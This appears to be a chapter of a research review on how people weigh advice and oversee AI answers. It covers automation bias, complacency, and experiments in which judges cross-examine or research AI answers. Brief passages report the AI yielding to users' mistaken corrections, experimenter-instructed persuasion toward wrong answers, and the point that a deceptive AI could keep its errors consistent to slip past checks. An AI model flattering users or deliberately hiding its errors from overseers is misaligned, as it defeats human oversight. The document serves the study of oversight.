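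People combine estimates accurately when none of the estimates is their own, according to *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on the subject, so they don't seem to be bad at combining estimates in general. Yaniv et al. (2012) discuss one explanation for the difference, that people have access to their own reasons but not to the adviser's. They also report that people give a group of other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If the opinions are independent, eight should count for much more than two.

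*Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own view. Some discounting is sensible, because advice that differs greatly from a well-informed guess may well be wrong. But good advice can also differ greatly from a bad guess, and people with bad guesses need advice the most.

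### Scoring people against the best possible use

Neither kind of experiment fully describes what an ideal person would have done with the advice. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a task simple enough that they could calculate this. Participants looked at images of blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. This was hard to see because each dot in a blue image had only a 52 percent chance of being blue. An automated aid that was right 93 percent of the time gave participants its answer, in some experiments with an estimate of how strong the evidence was.

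The researchers measured how well people could tell the two kinds of image apart with a statistic called *d′*. It is 0 for someone who is guessing and close to 5 for someone who is almost never wrong. For a person and an aid whose errors are unrelated, the best possible combined score is

*d′* (team) = √(*d′* (person)² + *d′* (aid)²)

An unbiased aid that is right 93 percent of the time has a *d′* of about 2.95. An unbiased person who is right 84 percent of the time has a *d′* of 2, so the ideal team has a *d′* of about 3.57 and is right 96 percent of the time. The team can beat the aid because some images are clearer than others, and the person's and the aid's judgments both partly reflect how clear each image is. The table compares this ideal with cruder strategies for the same person and aid.

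| Strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weigh both parties' evidence by its strength | 96% |
| Always accept the aid's answer | 93% |
| Accept the aid's answer 93% of the time, otherwise use one's own | 92% |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 89% |
| Ignore the aid | 84% |

Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' scores with seven models of how a person might combine their judgment with the aid's. The scores were closest to the two least efficient models, which are the two that involve chance for the person in the table. Participants gained about as little from the aid as if they had followed one of these models, but other strategies could produce the same scores, so the result doesn't show that they decided by chance. They did no better when the aid also reported the strength of its evidence.

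Participants may have been overriding the aid on too little evidence, an error described by an older model. If an aid that is 93 percent accurate calls an image blue, then under the odds rule a person should override it only when their own evidence favors orange by more than 13 to 1. Earlier studies reviewed by Bartlett and McCarley found that people do demand stronger evidence to contradict an aid, but not nearly strong enough.

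*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding with people looking for knives in X-ray images of luggage. Similarly, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) found that people used an automated aid much less efficiently than people working in pairs used each other's help.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 people in which performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when people most need to follow the aid. This could happen if people don't follow a more reliable aid more often. For example, a person who is right 70 percent of the time and sides with the aid in half of all disagreements will score the average of their own accuracy and the aid's. With an aid that is right 75 percent of the time, they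 will score 72.5 percent, 2.5 points less than if they always followed the aid. With an aid that is right 93 percent of the time, they will score 81.5 percent, which is better than before but 11.5 points less than if they always followed it.

### Advisers that argue

The evidence so far suggests that people trust advice too little, but they can trust a language model's advice too much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked undergraduates 30 two-answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. They knew only that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

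In the first four discussions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student and was right for about half of the students.

Students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for an adviser that had always been right. But 61 percent of them still switched to its answer on the fifth question, versus 95 percent with the reliable adviser.

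The 61 percent who switched were less foolish than they seem. The student had been very unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. Because the adviser was now right half the time, following it did little harm on average. Across all groups, accuracy fell from 51 percent before the discussion to 47 percent after it. But the students did not know that the adviser's accuracy had changed. On a two-answer question, advice from an adviser with a record of being wrong is evidence for the other answer, so even a student with no opinion had a reason not to switch.

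A later experiment tested whether students would follow bad advice even when they were confident. The fifth question was the one that each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. An adviser that had given four wrong answers persuaded 21 percent of students, which was not clearly more than chance. An adviser that had given four right answers, and that students therefore had good reason to trust, persuaded 67 percent to abandon their correct answers.

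That experiment also tested students who were not told the correct answers. The bad adviser persuaded 48 percent of them and the good one 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier version with questions that students were unsure about, the figures were 89 and 90 percent. Students without feedback did rate the bad adviser as wrong more often, but this didn't affect whom they followed on the last question. This matters for people who check AI outputs, because they often never find out whether they were right.

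Students switched to the AI's answer more often when it argued for it. On the last question, 42 percent switched after a conversation, compared with 17 percent when the AI only stated its answer. This fits the idea that people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it. A language model gives reasons, good or bad, which removes one cause of discounting without making the advice more reliable.

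People also began by trusting the AI. In the final experiment, with GPT-5, they sided with it in 83 percent of first disagreements, compared with 50 percent for human advisers given the same instructions. After the AI had given four correct answers, the rate was 90 percent, which was not a significant increase. After two right and two wrong answers, it was 55 percent. A good record did help in one follow-up comparison, so trust can probably rise as well as fall. The results generally fit those of Yaniv and Kleinberger, who found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

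Students could tell true arguments from false ones only if they already knew something. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimate that when a student was 50 percent confident, an AI arguing for the truth was about one percentage point more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood. When the student was 90 percent confident, the difference was about 17 points, almost entirely because students who were confident and right were harder to mislead.

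All of these advisers had instructions to persuade, and in some groups at least half of their arguments were for wrong answers. An assistant that picks its own answer and simply explains it might be less persuasive. Its errors might also be harder to catch, since it would not have to defend an answer it could recognize as false. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up defending such answers, particularly on a question about how fast a sourdough starter grows.

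### Experts who answer first

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied much more knowledgeable people, running quiz tournaments for 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions.

The teams' first answers were right 43 percent of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate 59 percent, and the teams' final answers 82 percent. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored only 78 percent, so this is a clear case of complementarity. The question writers had aimed for it by choosing topics where people and AI systems have different weaknesses. The open-ended answers also helped, because a player who can't recall a name may recognise it on the screen, which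 isn't possible when the task is to choose between two Lojban sentences.

The teams still made mistakes in both directions. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 percent of the cases where doing so would have helped (under-reliance), and switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance). These rates work out to about 22 and 10 decisions out of 1,440. The teams leaned slightly towards too little trust, but they were mostly very good at judging when to follow the AI.

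Teams did much worse when one of the AIs gave the same wrong answer they had, with under-reliance rising to 64.5 percent. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but it could also be good reasoning that happened to fail. When a team and an AI independently come up with the same name out of thousands, they are usually right, so it is sensible to stick with that answer. The 64.5 percent covers only cases where the team was wrong. To separate bias from bad luck, we would also need to know how often teams were right when one AI agreed with them.

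The AIs' confidence scores were little help in settling such disputes. Teams that cited a confidence score as their reason for choosing an answer were right 52 percent of the time. Different developers had built the AIs, so a score of 90 percent from one system could mean something quite different from the same score from another.

The tournament also tested how well teams could decide in advance whether to trust an AI. On questions where any player could buzz in, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and together they got 79 percent of the benefit that perfect timing would have given. They usually muted too late, after the AI had lost them points. But when they muted too early, they did so by almost ten questions and lost more of the AI's good answers. Teams could see how the AIs were doing, and they got better at choosing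 between them over the rounds.

### Too much trust or too little

These studies disagree partly because their designs gave people different chances to trust the AI too much or too little. With the 93 percent accurate aid and the 84 percent accurate person, only the aid is right on about 15 percent of images, and only the person is right on about 6 percent, so people who err at random will seem to trust the aid too little. When Jones and colleagues had the AI argue against answers that students had got right, the only possible mistake was to trust it too much.

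The people also differed in how much they already knew. Baseball fans and quiz players relied on their own knowledge, sometimes too much. Students who had no idea whether an answer was right couldn't challenge a fluent argument. In every experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who started out more confident were less likely to change their minds. The quiz teams varied in the same way, with one strong team trusting the AI too little and one weak team trusting it too much. Most research reveals little about these differences, because 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices.

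The form of the advice matters too. The juror equation gave only a prediction, and many participants never asked for it. GPT-4.5 also gave reasons and answered objections. People need feedback to correct their first impression of an adviser, but in the juror experiment feedback didn't always correct participants' view of their own ability.

The Lojban judge knows little about the subject, reads an argument and never learns the correct answer. These conditions encourage the judge to accept GPT-4's advice and make it hard to notice when GPT-4 is wrong.

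### Why reliable aids get less attention

People can also go wrong by failing to look at the evidence they should weigh. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In a typical experiment, participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system monitors the engine gauges. They are supposed to step in if the automation misses a fault. They monitor the gauges well when that is their only job, but when they have other tasks they miss many of the automation's failures, particularly if it has worked consistently until then.

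Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this *complacency* to how people direct their attention. People check where checking has been useful, so they have little reason to check a reliable system. Both experts and novices become complacent, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

A judge who checks the answers of an AI that is 75 percent accurate will come across an error about once in every 4 answers. At 95 percent accuracy, this falls to once in 20, and at 99 percent, once in 100. Long runs of correct answers make further checks seem pointless, and a judge who expects to find no errors may read less carefully even when they do check.

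Complacent judges can still get better results than attentive ones if their AI is sufficiently more accurate. A judge who catches half the errors of an AI that is 75 percent accurate, and never overrules a correct answer, lets through 12.5 errors in every 100 answers. A judge who accepts every answer from an AI that is 95 percent accurate lets through 5.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Some recruiters had a better AI, some had a worse one and some had none. Those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to just select the candidate the AI recommended. Recruiters with the worse AI also learned to work with it better as they went along.

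The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who seem to have stopped using their own knowledge. In the baseball experiment, the people who knew most did worse because they insisted on using theirs. Experts can therefore rely on an AI too little or too much, and telling them to trust it more could fix the first problem but worsen the second.

### When checking is worth the effort

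Complacency may be a reasonable response to how long checking takes. The Lojban judges had about twenty minutes to search the web for each question, or 16 hours for all 48. If a judge used all of that time, corrected half of GPT-4's 12 errors and changed none of its right answers, each correction would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the AI were 95 percent accurate, there would be only 2.4 errors on average, and correcting half of them would take more than 13 hours per correction. That much checking probably isn't worthwhile for a translation exercise, but it might be for a surgical decision, where an error can do more harm.

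Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn for being right. If over-reliance were simply a fixed bias, effort and reward should not have made this much difference.

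Paying people to try harder should help when they can check the answer and may do harm when they can only speculate about it. This would explain why payment helped people with the mazes but made them do worse in the experiment on academic honours. A person who traces a path through a maze can see whether it reaches the exit, so extra effort leads to the right answer. Nobody can work out for certain from a student's grades whether they won honours, so extra effort mostly produced reasons to depart from the formula.

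Even people who want to check advice have limited time and attention. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that people may accept a model's output without checking it properly when a task demands more thought than they can spare. They also cite evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking over-rely less. Jones and colleagues found the same with language models, but a typical student and one who scored well above average on this trait differed by only about 4 percentage points.

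Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

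Both groups had AI advice, so the difference between them combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the benefit the other group got from correct ones on the same cases. Measuring over-reliance in the strict sense would require a third group of doctors who diagnosed the same cases without AI.

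## Questioning the AI before deciding

The Lojban judge can read GPT-4's argument but cannot ask it anything. In other experiments, judges could chat with the AI for as long as they liked, so they could cross-examine it by asking about the same point in several ways and looking for contradictions.

### How cross-examination works

In one question from a 2022 experiment by Anthropic, a widower sold farmland under a deed that limited later buyers to single-family homes on plots of at least two acres. The judge had to decide whether this limit was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant.

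The judge began by describing the sale and asking what the limit was an example of, without listing the options. The AI called it a restrictive covenant, which was not one of the four. The judge then reset the conversation, so that the AI could no longer read its earlier replies, and asked it to define the three kinds of covenant. When the judge asked which of them would cover a limit on plot size and type of home, the AI chose a negative covenant. After another reset, the judge gave it the whole scenario with all four options, and it again chose a negative covenant, which was the right answer.

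Resetting the conversation is useful because a language model bases each reply on what came before. Once it has made a mistake, its later replies tend to be consistent with that mistake, and only a fresh conversation shows whether it would repeat it. Some participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset after each one. If the AI calls two incompatible options true, at least one reply must be wrong.

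A contradiction, like an unconvincing argument, is evidence against an answer only if it occurs more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The judge can spoil this evidence by asking leading questions. Anthropic's participants found that the AI readily accepted their corrections. This helped when they had spotted a real error, but the AI sometimes went along with their misunderstandings too. If an AI gives up right answers under pressure as easily as wrong ones, the judge can't treat its backing down as evidence that the answer was wrong.

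The order of the questions may also matter. Participants found it helpful to ask for specific facts and definitions before asking for the answer, and one wrote that this kept them from "get[ting] primed into believing false answers". This fits the earlier point that judges who read the AI's argument first will share more of its errors.

### An encouraging result

Anthropic tested conversation with an AI on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions from school to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the AI and another 100 without it. They could not use the web.

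| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with the best automatic prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote of people with the AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best automatic prompting method had the AI reason through each question 20 times and a second model pick the best attempt. People who chatted with the AI still beat this method by about ten points, so there was complementarity on both sets of questions. In the table, confident participants' votes counted for more.

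The figures for people come from only four participants per question set. Anthropic left out one person from each group who did far better than the others without help, scoring 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY, because the study was about people who know less than the AI. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which real judges often don't. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy with the AI rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves.

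Talking to the AI also made people too confident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54 to 80 percent, slightly more than their accuracy did. The group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81 percent of them.

### Longer conversations, fewer right answers

Anthropic suggested that participants did well because of how they questioned the AI. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, more questioning went with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before right answers and 5.60 before wrong ones, and they did best when they sent none. They were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the gap was larger, with 3.61 messages before right answers and 5.80 before wrong ones.

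Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a simple strategy: answer the question if you know the answer, and otherwise defer to the AI. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole MMLU result. If people either know an answer or guess blindly among four options, a score of 57.2 percent means that they know about 43 percent of the answers. Suppose they keep those and accept the AI's answer to everything else. If the AI is right on 57.2 percent of the remaining questions too, they score

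0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

or 75.6 percent, almost exactly the 75.4 percent that participants achieved. People's knowledge isn't really all or nothing, and the AI may do worse on questions that people find hard, so the close match is partly luck. But participants could have reached this score without ever detecting an error in the AI's reasoning.

The transcripts don't prove that they used this strategy. People ask more about questions they find difficult, and they get difficult questions wrong more often, so wrong answers would tend to follow longer conversations even if every message helped. Finding out whether questioning helps would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to ask more or fewer questions.

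On QuALITY, there was no such pattern. Participants sent an average of 4.53 messages before right answers and 4.54 before wrong ones. They had no time to read the story, so they could rarely have known the answer without help, but they could check what the AI told them. Many asked for a quotation that supported its answer and then searched the text to see whether it was real. This is a better test than looking for contradictions, because the story is evidence independent of the AI.

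### When the AI knows more

If people gain by answering what they know and deferring on the rest, the gain must shrink as the AI improves. A person who knows 43 percent of the answers can correct at most 43 percent of the AI's errors, if those errors are spread evenly across the questions the person can and can't answer. This would add up to about 18 points to the score of an AI that is right 57 percent of the time, but only about 4 points at 90 percent and 2 points at 95 percent. The real gain would probably be even smaller, because a better AI will mostly have learned the common facts that people also know.

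A later experiment with MMLU questions found a similar difference between a stronger and a weaker model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) asked hundreds of online workers to answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44 percent of questions and worse on 39 percent. People using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone on 15 percent and worse on 57 percent. On physics, people scored 55 percent alone and 84 percent with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored 97 percent by itself.

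Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong although GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly 50 times out of 50. In most of them, people had not rejected a right answer, because GPT-4o had not given one. It gave the right answer in only 36 percent of the conversations, no clear answer in 43 percent, and a wrong answer in 21 percent. People had often asked a slightly different question or left out information that the AI needed. The experimenters had disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to put the question in their own words.

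Rewording a question sometimes helped. Chang and colleagues also examined questions that the AI almost always got wrong by itself but people got right after talking with it. In nearly half of these conversations, the AI gave the right answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In their trial, 1,298 people had to identify the medical conditions behind ten written scenarios. On their own, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group using sources of their choice. According to a summary from the publisher, Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes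 gave misleading answers.

A judge who has the question in writing can avoid much of this loss by pasting in the full text before asking anything else, but patients describing their own symptoms have no such text.

### Judges who don't know the subject

Recchia and colleagues wanted to know whether questioning an AI helps people who can't answer from their own knowledge. Before the experiment with the freelancers, they recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on surgery and one on which of two Lojban sentences was grammatical. The researchers gave each participant three questions that the AI had already answered correctly and one that it had got wrong.

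The AI was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One sentence in the extended paper attributes the 75 percent accuracy to GPT-4, but that paper's methods section and appendix list GPT-3.5, as does the conference version by Recchia and colleagues.

A tutorial told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and taught them the techniques that Anthropic's participants had recommended, including resets and true-or-false questions. Participants in this study gave a first probability for each answer, questioned the AI, and then gave a final probability. They could not look anything up elsewhere, and they typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

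The experiment varied two things independently, which produced four groups. Half of the participants first read two arguments from the AI, one for each answer. Half of all participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate on similar questions.

Participants' accuracy rose from about 56 percent before the conversation to about 70 percent after it (71 percent by a direct count, 69 percent in the researchers' statistical model). They would have scored higher, 75 percent, by accepting the AI's original answers. The average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53 to 81 percent.

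Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. After questioning the AI, a participant who started at 50–50 would typically have been about 82 percent confident in its answer if it was right and 69 percent if it was wrong. So, on average, questioning the AI made people more confident in its answers even when they were wrong.

The direct count of 71 percent, together with the number of AI errors that participants avoided, gives approximate totals for all 768 answers.

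| AI's original answer | Participant right | Participant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (576 cases) | about 473 | about 103 |
| Wrong (192 cases) | 72 | 120 |

Participants were right in 37.5 percent of the cases the AI got wrong, and wrong in about 18 percent of the cases it got right. The first rate is about twice the second, but with an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, it must be three times the second for the judge to be as accurate as the AI alone.

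Participants' own knowledge was too weak to make up the difference. When they said before the conversation that they were not just guessing, they were right 60 percent of the time. By the odds rule, someone with that record should still accept the answer of an AI that is right 75 percent of the time. The strategy that may have worked on MMLU could therefore help little here, and Recchia and colleagues did not find that short conversations were associated with better results. They had chosen hard questions because they doubted that the strategy would work with very capable AI systems.

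### How judges avoided the AI's errors

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant was right although the AI's original answer was wrong, along with the participants' notes on their reasoning.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant found contradictions, worked out the answer from several replies, or both | 40 |
| The AI now supported the right answer and did not clearly contradict itself later | 20 |
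| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have chosen the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant consulted an outside source | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

In 20 of the 72 cases, then, participants could get the answer right by believing what the AI told them. A language model's replies vary with the wording of the question and with chance, so its answer in the conversation could differ from its original one. Presumably it also switched from right to wrong in some conversations, which would explain some of the 103 right answers that participants seem to have spoiled. So 75 percent is an imperfect measure of what participants would have scored by accepting whatever the AI told them during the conversation.

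The 40 conversations in the first row are the best evidence that cross-examination can work. They are about a fifth of the 192 cases in which the AI's original answer was wrong. But Recchia and colleagues did not do a similar count for the cases where participants rejected a right answer. An AI can also contradict itself about a right answer, for example by getting a definition wrong after a reset. If contradictions also led participants to reject many right answers, the technique may have done as much harm as good.

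The bonus also tested participants' techniques. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions, of which it normally got 75 percent right. No participant's conversations raised its accuracy to the 85 percent required for the bonus, but one participant's raised it to 84.9 percent. Those conversations were unusually long, and they seem to have helped mainly by making the model reason for longer before it answered. The best result was probably also partly luck, because there were so many participants.

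Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference to participants' answers. We can infer little from this about whether paying judges for accuracy would work, because the bonus depended on how well an AI could copy the participants.

### Reading arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues expected the pair of arguments to reduce confirmation bias, because earlier research had found that people judge more fairly when they explicitly consider the opposite view. Participants who read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others scored 69 percent, but the arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Only the group without the arguments scored significantly below the AI's 75 percent, but this does not show that the other group matched the AI.

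The arguments did make people more cautious. A participant who started at 50–50 would have moved to about 74 percent confidence in the AI's answer after reading them, and to 83 percent without reading them. When the AI was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more often right. Recchia and colleagues did not find that these participants did worse when the AI was right, although people who trust an AI less would normally reject more of its right answers. They note that Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges, also found a benefit only when the AI was wrong.

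This result is promising but tentative. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and it rests on one AI error per participant, or about 96 in each group. They had predicted that the arguments would help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones when changing their probabilities, but they found no significant effect. Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because those who didn't read them were more confident in the AI, which was usually right.

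### Consistent errors

Cross-examination can catch an error only if the AI gives different answers at different times. Anthropic published an example in which the AI made an error but did not contradict itself. The question was which style of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The judge asked true-or-false questions and reset the conversation between them, as other participants in Anthropic's study had recommended. The AI first rejected "laissez-faire", adding that democratic leadership had produced the most work, and after a reset it rejected "authoritarian". The judge chose "democratic", but the right answer was "authoritarian".

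The AI had contradicted itself by putting laissez-faire leadership last in one conversation and authoritarian leadership last in the other. A very alert judge might have trusted it less for this, but none of its replies pointed to the right answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors by asking language models short factual questions and collecting 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

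The researchers then tested automatic methods for detecting errors. They scored each method by how often it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, with 50 percent being chance. A method that measures how much a model's answers vary scored between 82 and 92 percent on inconsistent errors but only 36 to 54 percent on self-consistent ones, partly because self-consistent errors are by definition the ones that don't vary. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, which is closer to what a judge does after a reset, scored between 53 and 75 percent on self-consistent errors. Changing the form of the question can therefore help detect errors that repeating it would miss.

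If progress mainly removes the inconsistent errors, cross-examination will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose an AI makes 25 errors in 100 answers, of which 5 are self-consistent, and a judge corrects the other 20, or 80 percent of the errors. If the AI improves until it makes only 5 errors of each kind, the same judge corrects 50 percent. The AI's accuracy has also risen from 75 to 90 percent, so there are more right answers for the judge to spoil. The judge now corrects more answers than they spoil only if they spoil less than 6 percent of the right ones, down from about 27 percent before the improvement. Recchia and colleagues add that a competently deceptive AI could deliberately keep its wrong answers consistent.

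A judge may do better to question a different AI. Tan and colleagues found that when one model, Qwen2.5-14B, made a self-consistent error, another, Llama3.1-70B, consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. The second AI may still be wrong in some other way, but the judge can look more closely where the two disagree. The judge can also consult a source that isn't an AI, as participants did when they searched the QuALITY stories for quotations. Recchia and colleagues didn't allow this in their experiment with GPT-3.5, but they let the freelancers with the Lojban translation search the web.

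## Researching an answer after seeing it

Recchia and colleagues tried to give the freelancers a better chance than the people who had questioned GPT-3.5, partly by letting them use the web. They recruited 106 people who had already completed a short version of the task, paid each of them at least $840, and spread the 48 questions over several weeks. There were 12 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and GPT-4 answered nine correctly in each subject. The researchers altered the law and surgery questions so that a Google search would not turn up the originals. Judges recorded their screens and agreed not to use other AI systems.

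### Research questions written by the AI

Half of the judges also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the sentence about the funeral, GPT-4 gave high priority to the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*. It gave medium priority to whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I" and whether a later phrase meant "can only". But both translations contain those two phrases, so confirming them would not have helped a judge tell which translation was better, though it might have left the judge more impressed with the AI.

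Recchia and colleagues report that experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong. The experts thought only 39 percent of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Even among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55 percent. The experts rated the fewest questions useful in Lojban, 4 out of 18, and the most in surgery, 10 out of 18.

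Judges with the research questions scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for judges without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true effect is probably between a loss of three points and a gain of one. A judge who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75 percent.

The research questions seem to have made judges doubt GPT-4's right answers but not its wrong ones. Both groups moved towards GPT-4's answer by the same amount when it was wrong, but the group with the research questions moved towards it less when it was right.

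### Two waves with different pay

Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves and changed the pay in between. In the first wave, judges earned $17.50 per question regardless of their answers, plus $100 if they explained their reasoning throughout. In the second, judges had to explain their reasoning and earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

| | With research questions | Without |
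|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (67 judges) | 72% | 74% |
| Wave 2 (39 judges) | 75% | 74% |

The research questions did significant harm in the first wave and made no significant difference in the second. The bonus may have encouraged judges to research more thoroughly, but the instructions changed too. First-wave judges started their 20-minute timer before opening the question, so reading six extra questions used up some of their research time, while second-wave judges started it after reading everything. First-wave judges who finished early also had to spend the remaining minutes checking claims in the AI's answer, but second-wave judges could stop. A rough calculation also suggests that a change of this size between waves could easily occur by chance.

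Judges without the research questions scored 74 percent in both waves, so there is no sign that the bonus made judges more accurate in general. Judges could have earned roughly $500 of the bonus by accepting every answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which payment for accuracy did help, and led people to seek and follow an AI's advice less often. But the advice in those experiments was usually wrong, so people gained by following it less for almost any reason, whereas GPT-4's answers were usually right.

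### Research raised confidence in wrong answers

The most important result is that judges became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, when they should have become less confident if research exposed errors. Each judge set the probability slider three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after researching it. Confidence in wrong answers rose between the second and third settings, with or without the research questions. It also rose in the second wave, when judges lost $15 for each mistake.

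Recchia and colleagues report these changes in log odds. The table converts their estimates into approximate probabilities for a typical judge who had no research questions and started at 50–50, assuming that right and wrong answers were equally convincing on first reading.

| Confidence in GPT-4's answer | Before seeing it | After reading it | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right | 50% | 69% | 88% |
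| GPT-4 wrong | 50% | 69% | 78% |

If wrong answers were less convincing on first reading, the middle figures would be lower and research would have raised confidence in wrong answers even more.

Judges learned something from the web, because their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong. They would still have done better to lose confidence in the wrong answers. Suppose a judge starts at 75 percent, and a search turns up a contradiction for 40 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. Under the odds rule, a judge who finds no contradiction should become 82 percent confident, and one who finds a contradiction should drop to 43 percent. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75 to 66 percent. A judge can reasonably gain confidence when a search finds no problem, but must then also lose a lot of confidence when it finds one.

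### Three explanations

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They suggest that judges became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims, even claims that did not settle the question. In the example above, a judge who stayed at 75 percent after finding a contradiction, but went up to 82 percent after finding none, would average 79 percent on wrong answers.

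Some judges' written explanations fit this account. One judge had used all of the research questions, found nothing that contradicted a wrong answer, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". But finding no contradiction is weak evidence for an answer when the judge would have found none even if the answer were wrong. The researchers picked these explanations as particularly clear examples, so we don't know how common such reasoning was.

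Alternatively, judges may have been slow to give full weight to what they already knew about the AI. They knew that it was right most of the time, yet after reading its answer they typically put the chance that it was correct at only about 69 percent, when 75 percent was warranted. They may have held back until they had done some research, then relied on the AI's general record when the research was inconclusive. One judge who couldn't understand a legal question gave this reason for leaning towards a wrong answer: "more often than not, AI is correct".

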